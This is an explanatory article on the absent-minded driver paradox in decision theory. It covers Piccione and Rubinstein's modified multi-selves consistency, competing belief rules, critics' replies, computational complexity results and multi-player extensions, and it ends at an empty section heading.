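# Modified multi-selves consistency and the absent-minded driver

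## What is the absent-minded driver problem, and why does it look like a paradox?

The absent-minded driver problem is a puzzle in decision theory, the study of how a rational person should choose. A driver has to pass two motorway intersections that look the same to him, and when he reaches one, he cannot remember whether he has already passed the other. The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced the problem in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997) as one of several examples, and it quickly drew most of the attention. It looks like a paradox because the plan that is best when the driver sets out seems to stop being best once he reaches an intersection, although he has learned nothing unexpected and wants the same things as before. In the same paper, Piccione and Rubinstein proposed a test for plans, called modified multi-selves consistency,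 as one way to resolve this difficulty.

### The story and its terms

A man sits in a bar late at night, planning his drive home. The second exit of the motorway leads to his house, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he passes both exits, he cannot turn back and has to spend the night at a motel, worth 1. When he reaches an intersection, he cannot tell whether it is the first or the second, and he knows this in advance. Piccione and Rubinstein also rule out any external device that would help him keep count. They suggest that readers who find it implausible to lose track of only two intersections imagine the seventeenth instead.

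In game theory, an *information set* is a group of decision points that the decision maker cannot tell apart when he is at one of them. The two intersections form a single information set, so the driver cannot plan to continue at the first and exit at the second, which is what he would most like to do. A person has *imperfect recall* if, at a later decision, he has lost information he held at an earlier one. Piccione and Rubinstein test for it by listing the information sets a person has met and the actions he has taken on the way to each decision point. With perfect recall, all points in the same information set have the same list. The driver's lists differ because he has taken no action before the first intersection but has already continued once before the second.

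In more ordinary cases of imperfect recall, someone forgets a fact he learned earlier or which of two moves he made. The driver has *absentmindedness*, a kind of imperfect recall in which one course of events passes through the same information set more than once. The definition is still current in computer science. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an absentminded player as one who cannot tell whether he has been in the same situation before. Levati, Uhl and Zultan (2013) give an everyday example in *Imperfect recall and time inconsistencies*. Two of them have mothers who take a daily pill for blood pressure and often cannot remember whether they have taken it. Absentmindedness can also arise without bad memory, as when an organisation gives identical instructions to many employees, none of whom knows whether a colleague has already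 acted.

### The driver without a coin

Suppose first that the driver can only choose between "exit" and "continue". If he plans to exit, he leaves at the first intersection and gets a payoff of 0, whereas if he plans to continue, he reaches the motel and gets 1. He therefore plans to continue.

When the driver reaches an intersection, he thinks he is equally likely to be at either one, since his plan takes him through both. Exiting would give him 0 at the first intersection and 4 at the second, an expected payoff of 2. Continuing as planned would give him 1, so he appears to have good reason to exit.

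But if he acts on that reason, it no longer holds. A driver who exits at any intersection he reaches never gets to the second, so he must be at the first, where exiting is the worst thing he can do. He should therefore continue. But if he always continues, he again thinks he is equally likely to be at either intersection, and exiting looks better again.

### The driver with a coin

The driver can do better by randomising, but only if he does so separately at each intersection. If he tosses a fair coin once in the bar and follows the result all the way, he gets 0 or 1 with equal chance, an average of 1/2. This is a *mixed strategy*, a lottery over complete plans, and it can never beat the best of the plans it mixes. If he instead tosses the coin again at every intersection, he has a one-in-four chance of continuing once and then exiting, which takes him home, and his expected payoff rises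 to 5/4. This is a *behavioural strategy*, a rule that gives each information set a lottery over actions, drawn afresh at every visit.

Only absentmindedness makes such a lottery strictly worthwhile for a lone decision maker. Piccione and Rubinstein prove this, crediting the result to a 1957 paper by the mathematician John Isbell. When no course of events visits an information set twice, the expected payoff is a straight-line function of the probabilities chosen there, and a straight line is highest at one of its ends, where the person simply picks an action. The driver's payoff has a curve in it, because he uses the same probability twice. Let p be the probability that he continues at an intersection. He gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so before he starts his expected payoff is

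4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

The slope, 4 − 6p, is zero at p = 2/3, so the best plan is to continue with probability 2/3 and exit with probability 1/3, for an expected payoff of 4/3. This strategy is *planning-optimal*, meaning it has the highest expected payoff as judged before the start.

Randomising does not remove the trouble at the intersection. Let a be the probability the driver gives to being at the first one. If he is there, a rule of continuing with probability p has its full value of 4p − 3p². If he is at the second, he gets 1 for continuing and 4 for exiting, or 4 − 3p on average. Taking the two together, he expects

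a(4p − 3p²) + (1 − a)(4 − 3p).

In this calculation, the driver chooses one p for the present intersection and any later one, while his belief about where he is stays fixed. The best choice is p = (7a − 3)/(6a), or zero if that number is negative. It equals the 2/3 of his original plan only if a = 1, which means he is certain that he has not yet passed an intersection. Piccione and Rubinstein find such certainty unreasonable in someone whose plan usually takes him past the first.

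### Where does he think he is?

How large a should be is a question in its own right. Piccione and Rubinstein's main answer, which they call a "consistent" belief, is a *visit-frequency belief*: the probability of being at each decision point is proportional to how often the strategy leads there. Imagine the driver making the same trip many times. He reaches the first intersection on every trip and the second on a fraction p of them, so

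a = 1/(1 + p).

For the best plan, this is 3/5. The formula looks like Bayes' rule for updating on evidence, but they warn that the resemblance is only in the notation. The denominator, 1 + p, is an average number of visits, which can exceed one, unlike a probability.

They also find a second rule reasonable. A *history-splitting belief* (their term is "Z-consistent") keeps each complete course of events at its original probability and divides it equally among the visits within it. The trip that ends at the first exit has probability 1 − p and contains one visit. The trips that go further have total probability p and contain two visits, one of which is to the first intersection. Adding up the shares of the first intersection gives

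a = (1 − p) + p/2 = 1 − p/2,

which is 2/3 for the best plan.

Both beliefs are far from certainty, so by the calculation above the driver wants to change his plan under either one. The table shows the belief a that follows from each plan and the new p the driver would then prefer.

| Planned p | Visit-frequency a | New p preferred | History-splitting a | New p preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
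| 2/3 | 3/5 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 5/12 |
| 1/2 | 2/3 | 5/12 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| 4/9 | 9/13 | 4/9 | 7/9 | 11/21 |

At p = 1 the rules agree, which is why the version without a coin needed no choice between them.

Piccione and Rubinstein raise one objection to history-splitting beliefs, which is that they can lead the decision maker to accept a losing bet. They change the example so that a fair chance event comes first, with outcomes left and right. If the outcome is left, the decision maker visits his information set once. If it is right, he visits it twice, provided that he continues at the first visit, as he plans to. At each visit, his history-splitting probability for left is 1/2. Someone offers him a bet that pays $1.10 if the outcome was left and costs $1 if it was right. He expects to gain five cents, so he accepts. But if the bet is offered at every visit, he wins $1.10 half the time and loses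 $2 the other half, an average loss of 45 cents. With visit-frequency beliefs, he gives left a probability of only 1/3 and refuses the bet.

The same set-up later became famous in philosophy as the Sleeping Beauty problem, as Elga (2000) acknowledges in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*. Researchers wake a sleeper once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and a drug erases her memory of each waking. "Thirders", including Elga, think that when she wakes she should give heads a probability of 1/3, while "halfers" think she should stay at 1/2. Visit-frequency beliefs lead to the thirder's answer and history-splitting beliefs to the halfer's.

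The losing bet does not settle that dispute, because it works only if the bettor considers each offer alone. A halfer who treats accepting now as a sign that he accepts at every visit will count the loss on the right as $2 and turn the bet down. Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, uses betting arguments to conclude that thirding suits causal decision theorists, who judge an act by what it causes, and halfing suits evidential decision theorists, who judge it by what they should expect given that they do it. Piccione and Rubinstein say they have no firm view on which belief is right, and use visit frequencies for the rest of their analysis.

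The choice of belief may matter more than Piccione and Rubinstein allowed. They thought the paradox survived under either rule, but Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, argues that a halfer escapes it. Under the best plan, history-splitting has the driver give 1/3 to being at the first intersection and about to exit, 1/3 to being there and about to continue, and 1/3 to being at the second. If he supposes that he is at the first, he should therefore think he is only 1/2 likely to continue, although the coin he is about to toss has a 2/3 chance of sending him on. Piccione and Rubinstein's calculation uses the 2/3. Schwarz uses the halfer's figure instead and has the driver assume that he makes the same choice at both intersections. The expected payoff at an intersection is then 4p − 3p², the same as in the bar, so the original plan stands. But the driver must hold the odd view that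 a coin he has yet to toss is less likely to send him on than its known chance implies. Elga's argument for 1/3 depends on the opposite idea, that someone who knows a fair toss is still to come should give heads 1/2.

### A plan that survives review

With visit-frequency beliefs, the driver who set out with p = 2/3 has a = 3/5 and now prefers to continue with probability 1/3. He expects 9/5 from changing and 8/5 from keeping to his plan. If he had set out with p = 1/3 instead, he would have had a = 3/4 and preferred 1/2. Starting from 1/2, he would have preferred 5/12, then from 5/12 he would have preferred 11/24, and so on, with each change smaller than the last.

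The steps close in on the one plan that leaves him nothing to revise. Piccione and Rubinstein call a strategy *time consistent* if no other rule for present and future visits would beat it, as judged at an information set with beliefs held fixed. To find it, put a = 1/(1 + p) into the formula for the best choice:

(7a − 3)/(6a) = (4 − 3p)/6.

Setting this equal to p gives 4 − 3p = 6p, so p = 4/9. The only time-consistent strategy is to exit with probability 5/9.

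The time-consistent plan, which is to continue with probability 4/9 at each intersection, is a poor one. Its expected payoff before the start is 4(4/9) − 3(4/9)² = 32/27, about 1.19, against 4/3 for the best plan. Even tossing a fair coin at each intersection is worth 1.25. So the best plan is not time consistent. This cannot happen with perfect recall, where a strategy is optimal exactly when it is time consistent.

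Piccione and Rubinstein call the criterion very strong. It lets the driver decide at one intersection what he will do at the next, and if he knows he could change his mind again there, he is naive to trust that decision. The conflict can also arise when the best plan doesn't involve chance. In another absentminded problem they construct, the best plan is to take the same action throughout, for a payoff of 1, but a person who reaches the relevant information set expects 1.5 from switching.

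People do seem drawn to revising their plans. Levati and colleagues had participants fill a virtual urn with 100 balls marked "exit" or "continue", from which a computer then drew. Participants did this once for each of 56 maps when planning, and twice for each map in a later stage, where so many maps were similar that it was hard to remember which they had already seen. They chose to exit more often in the later stage than in their own plans, across four variations of the experiment and ten sets of payoffs. Participants faced the second decision even if they had chosen to exit at the first, so the beliefs involved are not quite the driver's. The result is evidence about how people behave under absentmindedness, but it leaves open whether revising the plan is reasonable.

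### Two principles in conflict

A plan often stops being the best one because a person's tastes change or he learns how some chance event turned out. Neither happens to the driver. He knew in the bar that he would reach an intersection, and he still prefers home to the motel and the motel to the disastrous area. Piccione and Rubinstein therefore see a conflict between two principles that are both hard to give up. The first is that a person who has chosen the best plan need not check it again when the time comes to act, unless his information or tastes have changed, so the driver should keep to his plan. The second is that a person should always maximise his expected payoff given his present beliefs, which means the driver should change his plan.

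*The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997), a reply to the first round of critics, sharpens the conflict with a variant. At each intersection the driver runs a program that computes the rational strategy. He can then type Y to follow it, or N to continue with some other fixed probability from then on. If the program works, it seems he should type Y whatever the alternative. Yet if the program's strategy is to continue with probability 2/3 and the alternative is 1/3, typing N has the higher expected payoff by his own beliefs. Y is the right answer against every alternative only if the program's strategy is to continue with probability 4/9.

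Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern noticed a related oddity. In the bar, the driver would consider 4/3 a fair price for giving up the trip. At an intersection, he values the same trip, under the same plan, at 8/5 and would refuse that price, even though he was certain in the bar that he would reach an intersection.

Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, find the example provocative but deny that it contains any paradox or inconsistency. Piccione and Rubinstein reply that it is most paradoxical when the driver has no coin to toss, because a definition of rational choice should not depend on whether a randomising device is available. They regard commitment to the planning-optimal strategy as "obviously the normative rule of behavior", but say they have no firm view on how to resolve the paradox. Their most detailed resolution, modified multi-selves consistency, treats the driver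 at each visit to an intersection as a separate self who controls only what he does on that visit.

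## What does modified multi-selves consistency require, and does it pick out the best plan?

Modified multi-selves consistency adapts an idea that the economist Robert Strotz proposed in 1956 for people whose preferences change over time. Strotz treated such a person as a series of selves, none of whom can control what the later ones do. Piccione and Rubinstein start from a version in which each information set has its own self and all the selves want the same outcome. A plan is stable if no self can do better by changing his own choice while the others keep to theirs. For someone with perfect recall, planning one choice at a time in this way leads to the same behaviour as choosing the whole plan together.

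The driver has two intersections but only one information set, so under Strotz's device he has only one self, which controls both intersections. He therefore chooses one probability for the present visit and any later one. The only stable plan is again to exit with probability 5/9, which still conflicts with the best plan.

### One self for every visit

Piccione and Rubinstein modify multi-selves consistency by treating the driver at each intersection as a separate self. Each self assumes that his "twin-self" will follow the original plan if another intersection comes up, whatever he does now. The plan must still use the same lottery at both intersections, but a self who departs from it can act differently from his twin. They credit discussions with Robert Aumann and Roger Myerson for helping to shape this idea.

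To state the test exactly, let b be a strategy, X an information set, and μ(h) the visit-frequency belief that the decision maker is at decision point h, given that he is somewhere in X. Let V(h, x) be the payoff he expects if he takes action x at h and follows b from then on, including at any later visit to X. The strategy b has modified multi-selves consistency if, at every information set it reaches with positive probability, every action x that it sometimes takes there satisfies

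Σ μ(h)V(h, x) ≥ Σ μ(h)V(h, y) for every available action y,

where each sum runs over the decision points in X. If a plan randomises between two actions, they must therefore have equal expected payoffs. The test puts no condition on behaviour at information sets that the plan never reaches.

Under the best plan, p = 2/3, the driver gives probability 3/5 to being at the first intersection. His two options are worth

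exit now: (3/5)(0) + (2/5)(4) = 8/5

continue now: (3/5)[(1/3)(4) + (2/3)(1)] + (2/5)(1) = 8/5.

Exiting and continuing are both worth 8/5 on this visit, so no self can gain by deviating and the plan meets the requirement. (Page 19 of the 1997 paper seems to give this plan's exit probability as 2/3, but the paper's own calculation gives 1/3.) The driver also has no positive reason to use these particular odds, since any others would do equally well on this visit.

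When the driver could change his rule for both intersections at once, he expected 9/5 from switching to p = 1/3. The extra 1/5 came entirely from the possibility that he was at the first intersection and his new rule would also apply at the second. This gain disappears once he takes his twin's behaviour as given.

### Why the best plan always passes

Piccione and Rubinstein prove, as their Proposition 3, that every planning-optimal strategy has modified multi-selves consistency. The driver's case shows how the proof works. If his plan is to continue with probability p, then continuing now rather than exiting changes his expected payoff by

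(4 − 6p)/(1 + p).

The denominator is the average number of intersections he visits on a trip. Multiplying the gain from changing one visit by this number gives 4 − 6p, the slope of his expected payoff before the trip starts. So the gain from changing one visit, added up over all the visits, equals the gain from a very small change to the whole plan.

A plan is not the best if some self could gain by taking action y instead of x. Suppose we move a small amount of probability, ε, from x to y at that self's information set. To a first approximation, the expected payoff before the start rises by ε times the self's gain times the average number of visits to that set. The new plan can also change the actions at two visits on the same trip, but the chance of that is of order ε², so these double changes cannot cancel the gain if ε is small enough. The new plan is then better than the old one.

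For the driver, the argument also works in reverse. Continuing is better than exiting when p is below 2/3 and worse when p is above 2/3. Always exiting and always continuing both fail because the other action would be better, so p = 2/3 is the only strategy that passes. The time-consistent plan, p = 4/9, also fails, because continuing is worth 12/13 more than exiting under it.

The slope also explains where 4/9 comes from. Under time consistency, the driver has nothing to revise when 4 − 9p = 0, instead of when 4 − 6p = 0. The extra −3p is the effect of a higher p at the second intersection, which the driver reaches with probability p and where he loses 3 by going past his exit. Time consistency counts that loss twice, once for a driver at the first intersection who expects to control the second, and once for a driver already at the second.

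### What the result depends on

Proposition 3 depends on visit-frequency beliefs. With history-splitting beliefs, a driver following the best plan assigns probability 2/3 to being at the first intersection. Exiting is then worth (1/3)(4) = 4/3, and continuing is worth (2/3)(2) + (1/3)(1) = 5/3. He would rather continue for certain, so the best plan fails the consistency requirement. Under these beliefs, a plan of continuing with probability about 0.74 passes. Its expected payoff before the start is about 1.32, slightly below the best plan's 1.33. A self's gain from continuing no longer matches the slope of the plan's expected payoff, because history-splitting beliefs do not weight the intersections by how often the driver visits them.

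The driver must also be able to randomise, because without a coin neither of his two plans passes. If he plans to continue, he would rather exit, as before. If he plans to exit, continuing now gets him 4 instead of 0, because his twin will exit at the second intersection. The proof does not apply because a driver without a coin cannot shift a small amount of probability from one action to the other. Piccione and Rubinstein's resolution therefore does not cover the version without a coin, which they find most paradoxical.

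A further condition is that the decision maker's information sets sort decision points into groups that do not overlap, as standard information sets do. But a driver might recognise the first intersection when he is there and still be unable to rule it out when he is at the second. Board's *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver* drops this requirement and gives an example in which a planning-optimal strategy fails the modified multi-selves test.

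### Plans that pass without being best

Only the driver's best plan passes, because his payoff curve has a single peak and no other flat point. In other problems, inferior plans can pass too, even without absentmindedness, as in Piccione and Rubinstein's Example 3. A person chooses left or right, forgets which he chose, and then chooses again. The best plan is to go right both times. Going left both times also passes, because each self can change only his own choice, and changing one choice alone doesn't improve the outcome. Someone planning in advance could change both choices together.

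Absentmindedness can make the failure worse. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about decision theory, proposed a variant in which the driver gets 1 at the first exit, 0 at the second and 2 if he passes both. The best plan is obviously to continue. The expected payoff before the start is

(1 − p) + 2p² = 1 − p + 2p²,

and its slope is 4p − 1. Three plans pass.

| Planned p | Belief in first intersection | Exit now | Continue now | Payoff before the start |
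|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 4/5 | 4/5 | 4/5 | 7/8 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 | 2 |

A driver who plans to exit knows that he is at the first intersection. If he continued, he would expect his twin to exit at the second for a payoff of 0, so he exits and gets 1. The plan p = 1/4 also meets the requirement. The payoff curve is U-shaped with its lowest point at 1/4, where the slope is zero, as it would be at a peak. Exiting and continuing therefore have the same expected payoff, and no self can gain by switching, even though this is the driver's worst strategy.

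A stricter test does not remove this difficulty. The economist Pierpaolo Battigalli proposed that a self should also be able to revise behaviour at information sets that the original plan would never reach. According to Piccione and Rubinstein's reply to critics, he showed that every best plan passes this test and that every plan that passes has modified multi-selves consistency, but that a plan can pass without being the best. In Wei Dai's variant the stricter test makes no difference, since the driver always reaches the only information set.

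### How hard is it to find the best plan?

For any finite decision problem of this kind, the expected payoff calculated before the start is a polynomial in the strategy's probabilities. In *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) prove that a strategy satisfies modified multi-selves consistency exactly when it is a Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) point of that polynomial, meaning that no small permitted change raises the payoff to a first approximation. A KKT point can be the global maximum, but it can also be a lower local maximum, a local minimum or a point on the edge of the permitted range.

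A KKT point need not be the best even among nearby plans. In one example, a player can earn 5 only by going left on his first visit to an information set and right on his second. A plan to always take a third action, "centre", earns him nothing, but it passes the test because changing his action at a single visit cannot earn him the 5. Moving a small probability ε from centre, half to left and half to right, would change his behaviour at both visits and raise his expected payoff by 5ε²/4.

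Checking a plan is much easier than finding the best one. With perfect recall, a computer can find a best strategy in time that grows only moderately with the size of the problem. With imperfect recall, Tewolde and colleagues show that it is NP-hard to decide whether any strategy reaches a given payoff, even if there is only one information set. No known method solves NP-hard problems quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The problem remains NP-hard when only plans that pass are considered, because the best plan is always among them.

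Finding some plan that passes is easier, at least approximately. A program can start from any strategy and repeatedly adjust the probabilities to raise the payoff. The task becomes hard only if the answer must be extremely precise.

In *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, Tewolde and colleagues therefore look for plans that pass, which they call CDT equilibria because a self's present choice does not cause any change in his behaviour at other visits. They generated 61 test problems, the largest with a decision tree of about 23 million nodes. Some involve an AI agent that cannot tell simulated tests from real use and reaches real use only if it behaves well in the tests. In others, the decision maker searches a network for suitable people, such as blood donors, and for privacy reasons forgets each unsuitable person he checks. The rest are random.

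They compared Gurobi, a commercial program that searches directly for the best strategy, with gradient descent and regret matching, which search for KKT points. Gradient descent adjusts the probabilities in steps toward a higher payoff. For each action, regret matching keeps a running total of how much better that action would have done than the current plan. It then chooses among the actions with positive totals in proportion to those totals. In these problems, the amount added at each step is the gain from changing one visit, multiplied by the average number of visits.

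The table gives results for the main versions of each method. "Converged" means the method met its precision target within the time and step limits.

| Method | Problems on which it converged | Problems on which it had the best value, alone or tied |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| Gradient descent | 72.1% | 44.3% |
| AMSGrad, an adaptive form of gradient descent | 98.4% | 60.7% |
| Regret matching | 83.6% | 70.5% |
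| Regret matching+, which resets negative totals to zero | 90.2% | 70.5% |

Regret matching was often orders of magnitude faster than ordinary gradient descent. AMSGrad converged most often, but its score uses the best of 27 settings for each problem, while regret matching has no settings to tune.

On most of the small problems where Gurobi could establish the best possible payoff, the faster methods reached it too. But on one random problem with about 12,000 nodes, Gurobi took more than an hour to establish a best payoff of 1.00, while the other methods typically stopped between 0.90 and 0.97. Tewolde and colleagues also construct problems in which the payoff falls slightly across most of the range and then rises steeply near one end. Gradient descent and regret matching both go to the wrong end from almost any starting point, and the plan they find can be arbitrarily poor compared with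 the best.

### From one driver to several players

In games with more than one player, the one-visit test can provide a solution when the usual ones do not exist. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, describe a policeman chasing the absent-minded driver. He waits either at the first exit or at the end of the highway, and he always catches her at the second exit because of a camera. If she escapes, she gets 1 and he gets −1; otherwise both get 0.

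This game has no Nash equilibrium in behavioural strategies, meaning no pair of strategies in which each player's strategy is the best reply to the other's. If the policeman waits at the first exit with probability q, the driver's expected payoff is

p²q + (1 − p)(1 − q).

This curve is U-shaped in p (or a straight line if q = 0), so randomising never beats the better of always exiting and always continuing. But if she always does the same thing, the policeman can wait in the right place, and she will then want to switch.

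If each player can change only one visit at a time, there is an equilibrium in which the driver continues with probability about 0.62 and the policeman waits at the first exit with probability about 0.45. At an intersection, the driver's expected payoff is about 0.34 whether she exits or continues. But as in Wei Dai's variant, her strategy has the lowest expected payoff of any she could use against this policeman, judged before the chase. It gives her about 0.38, while always exiting would give her about 0.55.

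Lambert and colleagues prove that every finite game with imperfect recall has an equilibrium of this one-visit kind. They define four versions, from a direct extension of Piccione and Rubinstein's test to stricter ones that also rule out threats a player would have no reason to carry out. With perfect recall, all four reduce to standard equilibrium concepts. Their existence proof uses visit-frequency beliefs, and they leave open whether it would work with other beliefs. They accept that their equilibria are less suitable when players have more control over their future actions.

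Wittbrodt (2026), in *Bargaining with Absentmindedness*, applies the approach to negotiations with a deadline. In each round, a proposer offers one of two deals, and a respondent who cannot tell the rounds apart accepts or rejects it. Both prefer either deal to none, but they disagree about which is better. With perfect recall, the respondent would accept either deal in the last round, so the proposer would get her preferred deal immediately.

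When the respondent is absentminded and both sides are patient enough, there are three kinds of equilibrium. In the first, the proposer gets her preferred deal immediately. In the second, the respondent gets his immediately, because he would probably reject hers. In the third, the proposer insists on her preferred deal until the final round, when she sometimes concedes. The respondent accepts her preferred deal with a probability equal to her payoff from conceding divided by her payoff from getting her way. For example, if conceding is worth half as much to her, he accepts half the time. Agreement may therefore come late or not at all.

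In this model, unlike in the policeman game, the one-visit test picks out best replies. Wittbrodt proves that the equilibria are the same as those in which the respondent commits in advance to the best single probability of accepting. The respondent therefore need not have a poor memory, and could be a committee whose members know the date but have instructions that do not depend on how many rounds remain.

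## Should the driver treat his choice at the other intersection as fixed?

The driver's best plan passes the one-visit test only because each self treats the choice at the other intersection as fixed. Piccione and Rubinstein, who thank Aumann for helping to shape this idea, offered it as one of several possible assumptions. Aumann, Hart and Perry then argued that it is the only correct one. They called Piccione and Rubinstein's analysis "unsound" in an early abstract and softened this to "questionable" in the December 1996 revision, but concluded in both versions that there is no paradox.

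### What the driver can decide at an intersection

Aumann and colleagues start from the premise that the driver can decide what to do at the intersection he has reached, but not at the other one, "where he isn't". He also knows that the two intersections look the same to him, so he will reason the same way at both.

The best plan follows from these two premises. Suppose the driver continues with probability p now and expects to continue with probability q at the other intersection. His belief about where he is depends only on q, because he can be at the second intersection only if he has already continued at the first. He gives probability 1/(1 + q) to being at the first, where he expects p(4 − 3q), and q/(1 + q) to being at the second, where he expects 4 − 3p. Altogether he expects

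(4p + 4q − 6pq)/(1 + q).

With q fixed, his expected payoff rises with p when q is below 2/3 and falls when q is above 2/3. Since he reasons the same way at both intersections, p and q must be equal, which is possible only at 2/3. To revise the whole plan on the road, he would have to change q along with p, which Aumann and colleagues think he cannot do.

In some problems, inferior plans also pass the test. Aumann and colleagues answer that an absent-minded person can coordinate his choices only before he starts out, so he should pick the best plan then. On the road, he will find no reason to depart from it.

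### The forgetful passenger

Grove and Halpern noticed that even a driver who keeps to the best plan values the trip at 4/3 in the bar and at 8/5 on the road. *The Forgetful Passenger* (Aumann, Hart and Perry, 1997) shows that a similar change can happen to a passenger who has no control over the car. At each of two intersections, the car exits with probability 1/2. The passenger cannot tell the intersections apart or remember whether he has already passed one. At the start and at each intersection, he can pay $30 for a lottery ticket that wins $100 if the car passes both exits.

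At the start, the chance of winning is 1/4, so the passenger would lose $5 on average by buying. At an intersection, he thinks he is twice as likely to be at the first as at the second. His chance of winning is now

(2/3)(1/4) + (1/3)(1/2) = 1/3,

and he expects to gain $3.33. He therefore refuses the ticket at the start and buys it at an intersection, although he knew all along that he would reach one.

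The explanation is that a passenger who buys at one intersection buys at every intersection he reaches. Half the time he buys one losing ticket and loses $30. A quarter of the time he buys two losing tickets and loses $60, and a quarter of the time he buys two winning tickets and gains $140, so on average he gains $5. A ticket is a bad buy at the first intersection, just as it is at the start, but a good one at the second, where it has an even chance of winning.

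Aumann and colleagues say that the passenger's case has nothing to do with the driver's problem. The passenger's two decisions are about different purchases, one at the start and one at an intersection. The driver plans in the bar what to do at the intersections, then compares that plan with what he does there. If the passenger made such a plan, he would plan to buy at every intersection, and would do so.

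The change in value can occur without absentmindedness. In a second example, the passenger only forgets something he knew earlier, and his chance of winning is certain to rise from 1/3 to 1/2. These examples explain why the driver can value the same plan differently on the road, but they don't show what he controls there, because buying a ticket is the passenger's better choice whatever he does at the other intersection.

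### Other answers about control

The other replies published in 1997 differ over whether the driver plans in advance and how much he controls later.

Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, removes the planning stage and replaces the driver with two agents who receive the same payoff. Chance decides which agent is assigned to the first intersection, and neither learns the result. If they continue with probabilities p and q, their expected payoff is

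2p + 2q − 3pq.

This is half the numerator in Aumann and colleagues' formula, so an agent who takes q as given makes the same choice as their driver. According to Deck and Sarangi's *Inducing Absent-Mindedness in the Lab* (2006), the economist Bart Lipman pointed out that the two approaches use the same calculation. If both agents must use the same strategy, the only equilibrium is to continue with probability 2/3.

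But Gilboa's game also has an uneven equilibrium, in which one agent always exits and the other always continues. Half the time the agent who continues comes first and they get home; otherwise they end up in the disastrous area. Their average payoff is 2, which no plan can give the original driver. He can't tell which of the two agents he is supposed to be, and Aumann and colleagues' second premise rules out different behaviour at the two intersections.

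Piccione and Rubinstein doubt that anyone would see himself as two selves, equally likely to act first, who each take the other's choice as given. They also object that Gilboa's formulation rules out control over a future intersection by definition, so the paradox cannot arise.

In *Dynamic Consistency and Imperfect Recall*, Battigalli (1997) uses a problem about ordinary forgetting to explain why his stricter test adds control only at points the original plan would never reach. A chance event comes out left or right with equal probability. A woman sees the outcome and can then stop with a payoff of 2 or go on. If she goes on, she forgets the outcome and has to guess it. A correct guess is worth 5 if the outcome was left and 6 if it was right, and a wrong guess is worth nothing. Her best plan is to stop after left, and to go on after right and guess that the outcome was right, which gives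 an average payoff of 4.

When she sees left, she might want to go on and guess left for a payoff of 5. Battigalli asks how she could carry out this change of plan. By the time she guesses, she will have no sign that she departed from the plan. She will conclude that the outcome was right, guess accordingly and get nothing.

Piccione and Rubinstein accept this for a team whose members cannot communicate, but they point out that someone who cannot pass on information may still be able to pass on an order. An officer in the field may be unable to describe the enemy's position to the artillery but still able to tell them to fire. Similarly, a person may forget the details of a report but remember what she decided to do about it.

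Joseph Halpern lets the driver revise his whole plan, but only at the first intersection. The driver then faces the same problem as in the bar and chooses 2/3 again. One possible justification is that a driver who wants to change his plan would have done so at the first opportunity, so he must be at the first intersection. Piccione and Rubinstein reply that a driver should then also draw a conclusion from being content with his plan, and being content does not rule out the second intersection.

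All these approaches recommend 2/3, but for incompatible reasons. For example, Halpern's driver can change what he does at both intersections, while each of Gilboa's agents controls only one. Lipman doubted that there is one true way to model how a person with imperfect recall sees his situation. He also described a driver who controls later intersections as well as the current one, which leads back to the time-consistent plan, p = 4/9.

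### A program the driver can overrule

Piccione and Rubinstein agree with Lipman. Aumann and colleagues had dismissed control over the other intersection as a "mysterious psychic process". But holding the choice there fixed is also an assumption, and Piccione and Rubinstein ask what process leads the driver to believe that a change in his present action is an isolated event that gives no evidence of what he will do later in identical circumstances.

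A reasonable defence of that assumption is that the driver imagines departing from his plan only to check whether it is stable, and if it is, he never departs from it. Battigalli adopts the one-visit calculation partly because it matches how game theorists usually test strategies. This shows that the test is natural, but not that a driver who can change his later behaviour should ignore that possibility.

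The two sides also disagree about the driver without a coin. Piccione and Rubinstein consider this version the most paradoxical, although Aumann and colleagues supposed they would not find it particularly interesting. Neither of this driver's two plans passes the one-visit test, so he cannot get an answer from the premises that lead to 2/3.

In *Rational updating at the crossroads*, Milano and Perea (2024) summarise a later proposal by Schwarz, in which such a driver may settle into indecision. If he thinks he is 2/3 likely to continue (or 4/5, under a different assumption about his beliefs), both actions look equally good to him. But this is a belief about what he will do, and it does not determine which action he should take.

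Aumann and colleagues challenged Piccione and Rubinstein to produce an explicit scenario that displays a paradox. Piccione and Rubinstein replied that it is also impossible to produce an explicit barber who shaves all and only those who do not shave themselves. Their closest attempt at such a scenario is the program test, in which the driver types Y to keep the program's strategy or N to erase the program and replace it. The test gives him some of the control that Aumann and colleagues deny him.

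Suppose the program's strategy is to continue with probability 2/3, and the alternative is to continue with probability 1/3. A driver who assumes that he typed Y at any earlier intersection assigns probability 3/5 to being at the first intersection.

| Answer | Payoff if at the first intersection | Payoff if at the second | Expected payoff now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y, p = 2/3 | 4/3 | 2 | 1.6 |
| N, p = 1/3 | 1 | 3 | 1.8 |

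A driver who types N the first time he is asked is following a plan worth only 1, compared with 4/3 for typing Y throughout. Typing N seems better only because of the gain at the second intersection. Someone who typed Y at the first intersection and N at the second would average 2, but the absent-minded driver cannot choose to type N only at the second.

If he always typed N when the question appeared, he would erase the program at the first intersection and never see the question again. On seeing it, he could therefore infer that he was at the first intersection, where N is worth 1 and Y is worth at least 4/3, so he should type Y. But if he always types Y, he may be at the second intersection, and N looks better again. Under this test, his reasoning is circular in the same way as that of the driver without a coin.

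Although p = 4/9 always passes this test, Piccione and Rubinstein do not recommend it for that reason alone. They say it is easy to find another test that p = 4/9 fails, and they take this as further evidence that the standard model does not specify what the driver can do.

### Experiments with absent-minded drivers

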